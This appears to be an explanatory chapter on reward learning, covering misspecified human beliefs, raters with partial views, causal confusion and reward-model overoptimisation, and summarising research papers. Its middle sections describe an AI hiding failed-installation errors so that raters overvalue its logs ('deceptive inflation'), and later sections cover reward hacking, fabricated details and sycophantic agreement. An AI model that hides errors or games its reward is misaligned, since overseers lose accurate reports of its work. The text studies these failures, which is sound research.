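Suppose a doctor makes the same mistake as the hospital program. The doctor values severe harm at −10 but gives treatment A instead of B because they believe A harms only 1% of patients. A learner that knows the true rate is 3%, and assumes the doctor knows it too, will conclude that the doctor values severe harm at no worse than about −6.7, since otherwise B would be the better choice. The learner therefore underestimates how much the doctor minds severe harm.

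The mistake affects later decisions. Suppose a new treatment C cures 90% of patients and severely harms 5%, and everyone knows these rates. C scores 0.40 under the doctor's real values, which is worse than B, but it scores at least 0.57 and beats both A and B under any values the learner still considers possible. The learner therefore recommends C, even though all its medical facts are correct.

False beliefs can even reverse the desire a learner infers. Someone who walks into the left-hand room may want to see a colleague and believe she is there, or may want to avoid her and believe she is in the right-hand room. In either case, the person is acting sensibly on their beliefs.

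### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this rule can identify what a person wants. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. They assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

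Any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner always turns one into the other. Three of the explanations that fit are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and would act the same way whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person hates everything they do and always picks the worst action.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation that fits must reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest. A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. The opposite flips the sign of every reward and tells the planner to flip the signs back, which leaves the behaviour unchanged.

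These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. The result about flipped signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. A learner could assume, for instance, that people act sensibly on their beliefs. That assumption rules out the person who always picks the worst action, but not the person avoiding a colleague. The learner also needs to know something about what people believe.

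### Almost knowing what someone believes

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that being nearly right about a person's beliefs may not help. In their Theorem 5, the learner assumes that a person plans with one transition function when the person plans with another. If the two differ at all, the inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one.

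The distance between two rewards measures how differently they rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. The theorem rules out any guarantee better than 0.5, so in the worst case the learner does no better than it would by picking a reward at random.

The proof uses payoffs that cancel. Suppose a person believes that pressing a button is equally likely to turn on a green light or a red one. Add 1,000 to their reward when a press gives green and subtract 1,000 when it gives red. At 50/50 odds the two payoffs cancel, so the person presses the button exactly as often as before. Nobody can tell from their behaviour whether the payoffs are part of what they want. If the real odds are 51/49 in favour of green, the payoffs are worth

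0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = +20

for each press. If the other rewards are around 1, an agent that knows the real odds and includes these payoffs in its reward will do little except press the button.

With the payoffs reversed, each press is worth −20. Two people with these opposite rewards behave identically as long as both believe the odds are even, so the learner has to infer the same reward for both. As the payoffs grow, the two rewards rank policies in almost opposite orders, and the distance between them gets close to 1. Any reward the learner infers must then be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. Reducing the error in the odds doesn't help, because larger payoffs can offset the reduction. At odds of 50.01 to 49.99, each press is still worth +200 if the payoffs are one million.

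Skalse and Abate also describe a less artificial case, in which an agent moves around a grid. The person whose behaviour the learner observes believes the floor is slippery, so that an agent heading right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. In fact the agent always goes straight. These payoffs fit their description:

| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
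|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On a slippery floor, both rewards average +1 for heading right, −1 for heading left and 0 for heading up or down, so the person would behave the same way under either. On the real floor, one reward favours going right and the other left.

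Wrong assumptions about how much the person discounts future rewards cause the same problem, but wrong assumptions about how randomly the person chooses don't, because they change only the scale of the inferred reward and not the ranking of policies.

Theorem 5 covers the worst case over unrestricted rewards, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to prove it. Few people would value a green light at 1,000. Skalse and Abate therefore suggest restricting the rewards that the learner considers. For example, if neither light could be worth more than 10 or less than −10, the hidden payoffs would be worth at most 0.2 per press at 51/49 odds. But the restriction must not exclude what the person wants. A limit of 10 would exclude the values of the hospital that puts a death at −100.

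### When the inference is stable

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also start with a worst case, in which actions can vary continuously, as with a steering wheel. A person's behaviour can then be arbitrarily close to the learner's model of it, and the learner can still infer a very wrong reward. But their construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they think is unlikely in practice.

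Their main result describes a reward by a list of numbers, its parameters, and limits the learner's error in them:

expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the learner's model of it, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c is larger when behaviour changes more sharply with the reward. If the learner is wrong only about the person's transition function, then

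D ≤ 2 × |A| × R × Δ / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and Δ measures the error in the transition function in the same way as ε_T in the simulation lemma. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, a discount of 0.9 and Δ = 0.02, D is at most 20. That is a loose limit, but halving Δ halves it, so a better model of the person gives a better guarantee. In Skalse and Abate's worst case, only a perfect model helps.

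The two papers disagree because Hong and colleagues make assumptions that exclude the cancelling payoffs. They assume that exactly one reward fits the person's behaviour best, whereas infinitely many rewards fit the button-presser's behaviour. They also assume *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that strengthening a preference never reverses a choice. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this assumption.

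Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the assumption of a single best reward. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 for the same event are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

Hong and colleagues tested their result on simulated people who moved around a grid and underestimated how often they would slip. They also tested it on a spacecraft-landing game, first with simulated players and then with data from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity. In every test, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the learner's model of the person improved. But the learner had to infer only one number, such as the horizontal position of the landing pad, so the reward could not contain hidden payoffs that cancel. The tests support restricting the reward, but they are weak evidence about rewards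 with many unknowns.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can be wrong about what an AI has already done, as well as about what an action will do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of an AI's work and have to guess the rest.

In one example, an AI installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The AI can try the CUDA installation with normal logging or add an instruction that discards error messages. Installing the driver adds 1 to the outcome's value, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the AI hides the error.

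If the log includes the driver but not CUDA, the AI either stopped after the driver or failed to install CUDA and hid the error. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. A more suspicious rater, who thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely, values it at −4.4. The table shows the value of each policy for two combinations of success rate and suspicion.

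| What the AI does after installing the driver | True value, 50% success | Rater's value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Rater's value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

Ordinary RLHF learns the rater's value and trains the AI to maximize it. When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to install it with normal logging, but the training favours hiding errors. It would no longer favour hiding them if the rater assigned a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, or about 83%.

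When CUDA rarely installs successfully, the AI should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log would assume the AI hid a failed installation. Training therefore favours attempting the installation, even though it will probably fail, because the rater can then see from the log that the AI isn't hiding anything.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

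Lang and colleagues define these two failures using the rater's average errors. Let J be a policy's true value and J_obs its value according to the rater. E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates a run, counting a run as 0 if the rater doesn't overestimate it. E⁻ is the same for underestimates. It follows that

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if the rater overestimates it more (higher E⁺) and it looks better to the rater (higher J_obs). It shows *overjustification* if the rater underestimates it less (lower E⁻) but its real value is lower (lower J). Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

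Hiding errors in the 50% case is deceptive inflation, because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5. Attempting the installation in the 10% case is overjustification, because it lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 and J from 1 to −2.5.

Their Theorem 4.5 applies when each state always produces the same observation and ordinary RLHF has unlimited comparisons. Then a policy that is best according to the rater but not in reality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best in reality but not according to the rater. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so by the equation above its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

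The theorem also covers direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

A rater who knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would value it correctly on average, even without seeing a log. But training keeps changing the policy, so a suspicion that was accurate at the start can become wrong later.

### Correcting for beliefs that the learner knows

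Lang and colleagues also tested a version of RLHF that uses an exact model of what the rater believes after seeing each log. With simulated raters, this version found the best policy in three of four test cases, and ordinary RLHF found it in none.

The approach failed in the 50% case in the table. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the AI had been set to hide errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the rater's choices. If the rater thinks them equally likely, payoffs of +1,000 for success with errors hidden and −1,000 for success with normal logging would cancel, just as the button payoffs do. The learner can't rule out these payoffs even if it knows the rater's beliefs, and an AI trained on them would hide errors. The same ambiguity existed in the 10% case, where Lang and colleagues attribute the approach's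 success to luck.

The rater's choices leave no such ambiguity in another of Lang and colleagues' examples, where the AI installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. For cases like this, they prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred value of each run.

### Inferring the rater's beliefs

In practice the learner has to find out what people believe. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) proposed estimating the reward, the person's beliefs about transitions and the real transitions together. Their method looks for the combination that makes the person's recorded actions and their results most probable.

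Herman and colleagues tested their method on a simulated traveller crossing terrain taken from satellite images. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. A traveller who avoids the forest provides evidence that it is hard to cross, even if no recorded journey enters it. Because the method used this evidence, it needed fewer journeys than methods that estimated the transitions separately. But they assumed in these tests that the traveller's beliefs were true, so they never tested it on false ones.

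*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal and beliefs together, then makes the same simplification by assuming that the person knows their surroundings perfectly.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, allow for false beliefs. They first observe a person performing tasks with known rewards and find the transition function that best explains the person's actions. They then use it to infer the person's reward in new tasks.

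A hospital could do something similar by asking the doctor which of two treatments causes severe harm less often, ignoring cures. If the doctor chooses A over a treatment with a known harm rate of 2%, the doctor must believe A's rate is below 2%. A value of −10 for severe harm is then consistent with the decision to give A, and the learner no longer has to conclude that the doctor minds harm less.

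One practice task isn't enough to infer the person's beliefs. If the only task is to reach a particular square, the learner can explain any behaviour by supposing the person believes every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or assume that the person's beliefs are close to reality. They also assume that the real transition function is known, that the person's beliefs don't change, and that the person acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. The assumption that beliefs don't change fails if, for example, a doctor learns something from a new study between the practice tasks and the real decision.

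In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues' method recovered the rewards of people with false beliefs. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than Reddy's. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that it is hard to separate rewards from beliefs using behaviour alone.

They also tested the inferred beliefs on 12 people playing the spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. An assistant program then replaced each player's command with one that would produce the movement the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with the assistant and 2.75 without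 it when asked whether the game carried out their intended actions.

This is only indirect evidence that the method had found the players' real beliefs. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier by itself. The study with people tested assistance, not reward inference, and the belief models in the continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable parameters. Modeling a rater's beliefs about medicine or software would take far more.

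Learning with bootstrapped return needs no explicit model of the rater's forecasts, because it puts them into a separate value function, but it still assumes that the rater knows what happened in the clip. Correcting for what a rater couldn't see requires a model of what they guessed, and Lang and colleagues point out that these guesses differ from person to person. They also doubt that people form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, so they suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter to them, and perhaps learning that model from data. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this line of research. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining cheap judgments based on partial logs with a smaller number of expensive ones from raters who see everything.

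## Why reward models fail outside their training data

Even if a developer corrects for every rater's beliefs, raters can judge only a small share of the cases an AI system will meet. A reward model has to score the rest using what it learned from the raters' comparisons.

Suppose a hospital trains a reward model on doctors' comparisons of written medical advice. The network doesn't store treatment A's harm rate separately from how bad severe harm is. Training adjusts the same weights to fit both, and tests only the scores of answers that doctors compared. A network that acts as if A severely harms 1% of patients and severe harm counts as −10 fits those comparisons as well as one that acts as if the figures are 2% and −5, since both subtract 0.10 from A's score. But the two networks give different scores when an answer states a harm rate. If an answer says that a new drug severely harms 4%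 of patients, the first network subtracts 0.40 and the second subtracts 0.20.

### Three causes of a wrong score

Suppose a reward model gives a higher score to an answer recommending treatment A than to one recommending treatment B, even though A severely harms 3% of patients and B is the better treatment.

The model may rely on a *false fact*. If its training data predates the trial that found the 3% rate, the model may still use the old figure of 1%.

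A reward model may rely on a *misleading feature*, something that accompanied good advice in the training data without making the advice good. For example, careful writers tend to cite trials and also to recommend better treatments, so the model can learn to reward citations. It then gives a high score to an answer that cites a trial, even if the trial found that the recommended treatment doesn't work.

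Or the model may have a *wrong valuation*, such as counting severe harm as −3 instead of −10. If few training comparisons involved severe harm, this mistake hardly affected the training loss.

If a reward model relies on a false fact, it needs newer information. If it relies on a misleading feature, it needs training examples in which the feature appears without the good outcome, or the good outcome without the feature. If it values outcomes wrongly, it needs comparisons in which severe harm determines which response is better.

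### Stating the outcome in the input

To find out which fault a reward model has, a developer can adapt the test that gave two hospital programs the true harm rate. The developer adds the true outcomes of both treatments to both answers and checks whether the ranking changes. This should correct a false fact but not the other two faults. To tell those two apart, the developer also moves the citation from A's answer to B's.

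The table shows A's lead over B for three idealised reward models with one fault each. The misleading citation is worth 0.15.

| Fault | Original answers | True outcomes stated | Citation moved as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate believed to be 1% | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Citation rewarded | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Severe harm counted as −3 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

A developer can also measure how much weight the model gives severe harm by changing the stated harm rate until the ranking flips. If A's cure rate stays at 70%, the ranking should flip at a harm rate of 2%. For the model that counts severe harm as −3, the ranking flips only at 6.7%.

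A real model is harder to test, because an unchanged score may mean only that the model ignored the statement. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this problem in language-model judges. The judge is given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. It should grade by the reference, but it may rely on its own knowledge instead. A useful control is to state a false outcome, such as that A severely harms half of all patients. If the score still doesn't change, the test can't identify the fault. The added sentences also make the input less like the training data, and a reward model may react to their style as well as their content.

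Such a test could be built from existing benchmarks. *VerifyBench* (2025) is mainly about judges that see a reference answer, but it also includes a prompt that asks the judge to grade a mathematics solution without one. If a judge misgrades a solution only when the reference is missing, it probably lacked a fact or couldn't work out the answer. If it misgrades the solution both with and without the reference, more facts may not help.

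### Causal confusion

Some of the best evidence that facts may not be enough comes from experiments with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). Tien and colleagues gave their reward models every quantity needed to work out the true reward, so missing information couldn't explain any errors. A program with access to the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

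| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The failures came from the learned rewards, not from the reinforcement learning. In the reaching task, for example, the learned reward scored the failing policy at 45.0 and the successful one at 3.4.

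The arm in that task folded up and spun. Given a recording of a folded arm and one of an arm touching the target, the learned reward correctly ranked the folded arm lower about 97% of the time. But the learned reward also increased with the speed of one joint, and no recording showed an arm spinning that fast. Joint speeds don't directly affect the true reward in this task. When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant quantities from the input, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

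In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and then on behind their head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so moving closer to the mouth also meant moving towards the back of the head. The learned reward favoured moving in that direction. For example, if the reward were the spoon's distance past the mouth in centimetres, a spoon 10 cm in front would score −10, one at the mouth 0, and one 10 cm behind it +10. The spoon's position is relevant to feeding, so this error could count as relying on a misleading feature or as misvaluing a relevant one.

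This kind of error is called *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates it to the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Tien and colleagues point out that the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal even though they received the true reward throughout training, whereas in their own experiments the reward was wrong.

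Current robot evaluators have a related weakness. Liang and colleagues built sets of real videos in which the usual cues of task success are misleading. In some, the robot moves without achieving anything, puts an object in the wrong place, or undoes a step it had completed. The scores that evaluators gave during an attempt tracked how far it had progressed more closely than whether the task's conditions held. The best evaluators' final scores were still good enough for choosing between whole attempts. However, training a policy on a score optimizes for that score more strongly than using it to sort finished videos does.

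### When an evaluator needs a causal model

A reward model can rely on a misleading feature without harm as long as that feature keeps accompanying good outcomes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what.

A causal model represents the world as a network with an arrow from each cause to its effects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Its *regret*, δ, is the gap between the best possible expected utility and the expected utility it achieves. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding 10 to everyone's blood pressure. A mixture applies one of several local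 interventions at random, with set probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain afterwards.

If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all tasks, its decisions and the utility function are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact if δ is 0. For small positive δ, the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret under these interventions.

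The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a program decides whether to flag patients for a disease without examining them. A flag earns 1 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not, and not flagging earns 0. The program learns that an intervention has given the disease to a random fraction p of patients and left the others alone. An optimal program starts flagging when the chance of disease passes 50%. If it starts at p = 0.375, the disease rate q among the other patients must satisfy

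0.375 + 0.625 × q = 0.5

so q is 20%. If the program's regret can be as high as 0.05, the same switching point shows only that q is between 16% and 24%.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent has to handle interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of outcomes but not their average. The agent's decision can't influence the variables that determine its utility, which rules out tasks like choosing a treatment. Richens and Everitt expect the proof could work without this last assumption.

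Grading a finished case satisfies this condition, because the grade doesn't change what happened. An evaluator that graded cases almost perfectly under all these interventions would therefore need an approximate causal model of whatever determines the correct grade. An evaluator that relies on citations must fail under some of these interventions.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model. The same records can fit either X causing Y or Y causing X, and more records of the same kind won't show which is true, just as more hospital records couldn't remove the confounding by severity. The theorem also takes the utility as given. An evaluator could understand exactly what each drug does and have no regret by its own standard, even if that standard counts severe harm as −3.

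### How optimisation creates new cases

Answers unlike a reward model's training data might rarely arise by chance, but training a policy against the model produces them. At first the policy's answers resemble the ones that raters compared. Each update then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and if citations score well, the policy soon writes answers with more citations than any in the training data. Training thus favours answers that the reward model overrates, just as an agent planning with a wrong transition function favours plans that the function wrongly predicts will turn out well.

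Developers usually limit this with a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. If the penalty has weight λ, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If an answer's score is 0.1 too high, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers when λ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when λ is 0.01. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that the influence of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty decreases.

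### Gao and colleagues' curves

Measuring how optimising against a reward model affects the true quality of answers would have required huge numbers of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

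The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They call this *overoptimisation*. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. For *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. α sets the initial gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives:

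| d | KL divergence | Number of answers, n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but it didn't overoptimise more. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

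Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score on average. The gold score would then be lower than the proxy score suggests, as in the optimizer's curse, but it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better within the range of lengths in the proxy's training data but not beyond it.

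The gold model defines the truth, so its labels cannot contain false beliefs or bad values. The curves therefore leave out the ways in which people's labels can fail to reflect their real interests.

### Low error doesn't guarantee low regret

The location of an evaluator's errors can matter more than their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two inaccurate reward functions in a model small enough to calculate exactly. Both overrate some output by as much as 0.9. The first overrates outputs that are rare at first. As optimisation against it gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The second overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

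Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons may not reveal how badly a policy that maximizes its score will do. Suppose the model scores every ordinary answer correctly, and the best of them is worth 0.9. The other 1% of the test data consists of an odd kind of answer that is worth 0 but scores 1. The average error is only 0.01, but a policy that maximizes the score will give only the odd answers, which are worth 0.9 less than the best ordinary answer. If the odd answers made up 0.01% of the data, the average error would fall to 0.0001, but the policy would still lose 0.9.

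Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), which they call an *error-regret mismatch*. For a fixed data distribution that covers everything the policy might do, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In the example, the odd answers can win only if the model overrates them by at least 0.9, so they cannot win if the average error is below 0.009. But for any fixed average error above zero, some data distribution allows a large regret.

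Similar problems remain when developers penalise the policy for moving away from the original one. If the new policy gives only odd answers that had a total probability of 1% under the original policy, its KL divergence from the original is ln(100), or about 4.6. With a penalty weight of 0.005, the penalty is 0.023. The reward model scores the odd answers 0.1 higher than the best ordinary one, so the policy still gains by giving them.

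Test accuracy has some value, but it doesn't guarantee that a reward model will produce a good policy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss hold up equally well when policies are optimised against them. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, accuracy wasn't strongly related to the resulting policy's performance, and some reward models with more than 99% accuracy produced bad policies.

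### Overoptimisation in 2026

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer open models. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families against proxies from the same two families. The gold score was the average score of two larger reward models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

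The two proxies were almost equally accurate, at about 80%, but led to opposite behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about some 300 laws, novels, towns and other things that don't exist.

| Policy | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, Qwen proxy | 10% | 97% |
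| Qwen, Llama proxy | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, Qwen proxy | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, Llama proxy | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and the Llama proxy gave them to answers that explained how to look something up. Both features often accompany good answers, but neither proxy checked facts. When a user suggested a wrong answer, policies that accepted it got about the same proxy score as those that didn't, although the accepting policies' gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. These results can't fully show whether the scoring errors came from a misleading feature or a missing fact, because a proxy with the information that a novel didn't exist might have scored a summary of its plot differently.

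Reward based on *rubrics*, written lists of criteria for each question, can fail in the same way. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score on questions not used in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In science, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The fall can also start very early. A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) dropped from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 questions between steps 15 and 45 of training as its proxy reward went up. Its KL divergence at that point was only about 0.007, far less than in any row of the best-of-n table, so no single divergence limit is safe for every reward. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously gotten wrong. Its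 answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

How far a policy can safely diverge from its starting point presumably depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues' law gives no way to set the divergence limit for a given number of comparisons, and focuses mainly on how to set it.

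### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models whose scores are combined, for example by taking the lowest. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates may get a lower score from another. This can help with misleading features, provided the models rely on different ones. It does little to correct a false fact that appears in all their training data or a wrong valuation that they learned from the same labels.

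Wang and colleagues tried an ensemble, training their Qwen policy on the lower of the Qwen and Llama proxies' scores. In 61.4% of comparisons, language-model judges preferred the trained policy's answers to those it gave before training. The figure was 66.6% for a policy trained on the Qwen proxy alone. Neither proxy detected factual errors, so taking the lower score couldn't correct for them. The ensemble also led to much longer answers. Penalising length directly did no better, at 60.4%, even though length was one of the features inflating the proxy's scores.

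Two proxies are a small ensemble. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and that ensemble members make related errors when they share pretraining.

### Labelling the policy's own outputs

A more direct remedy is to collect new labels on what the policy now produces and retrain the reward model. Once the policy has started adding pointless citations, raters can mark those answers down. This breaks the link between citations and good outcomes in the training data, so retraining works well against misleading features. It can also correct a wrong valuation if the new answers involve the neglected trade-off, but it corrects a factual error only if the raters know the truth.

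Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final gold score by

β × d × ln k

Ten rounds add 2.3 × β × d, and it takes a hundred rounds to add that much again. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, but that the gains diminish.

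A reward model may become unreliable soon after it is updated. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates brought the proxy reward model back into line with an expert model. But when the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

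Wang and colleagues instead replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random sample of the policy's answers, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Checking 20% of answers raised the judges' preference from 66.6% to 71.4%, while checking 2% with penalties ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the larger penalties, which let a few answers dominate each update. Checking the roughly 8% of answers on which the two proxies disagreed most did slightly better than checking a random 20%, at 73.1%. In practice, people or a stronger evaluator would have to do the checks, and their errors would enter the training.

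### REFORM

Developers can also look for a reward model's mistakes before a policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a method called REFORM for doing this automatically:

1. Choose the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, because these have the most influence on it.
2. Have a language model trained on the raters' preferences write a new version of each good answer. At each word, it considers its five most likely continuations and picks one that lowers the reward, with an adjustment meant to keep the text readable.
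3. Write new versions of the bad answers in the opposite way, using a model trained on reversed preferences and picking continuations that raise the reward.
4. Keep the new versions that the reward model ranks wrongly, label them correctly, and retrain from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

In one case, a refusal to help with a cyberattack, full of misspellings and stray capitals, scored −1.21, while an answer explaining how to carry out an attack scored 2.08.

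On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the procedure increased the number of training pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, while a competing method, RRM, increased it to 340,296. Pathmanathan and Huang then made test answers wordier, repeated or misspelled harmful words, or put them in capitals. The retrained models' rankings were more robust to these changes on average, though not to capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on this dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. Retraining from scratch was important because training the existing reward model further on the new examples alone reduced accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

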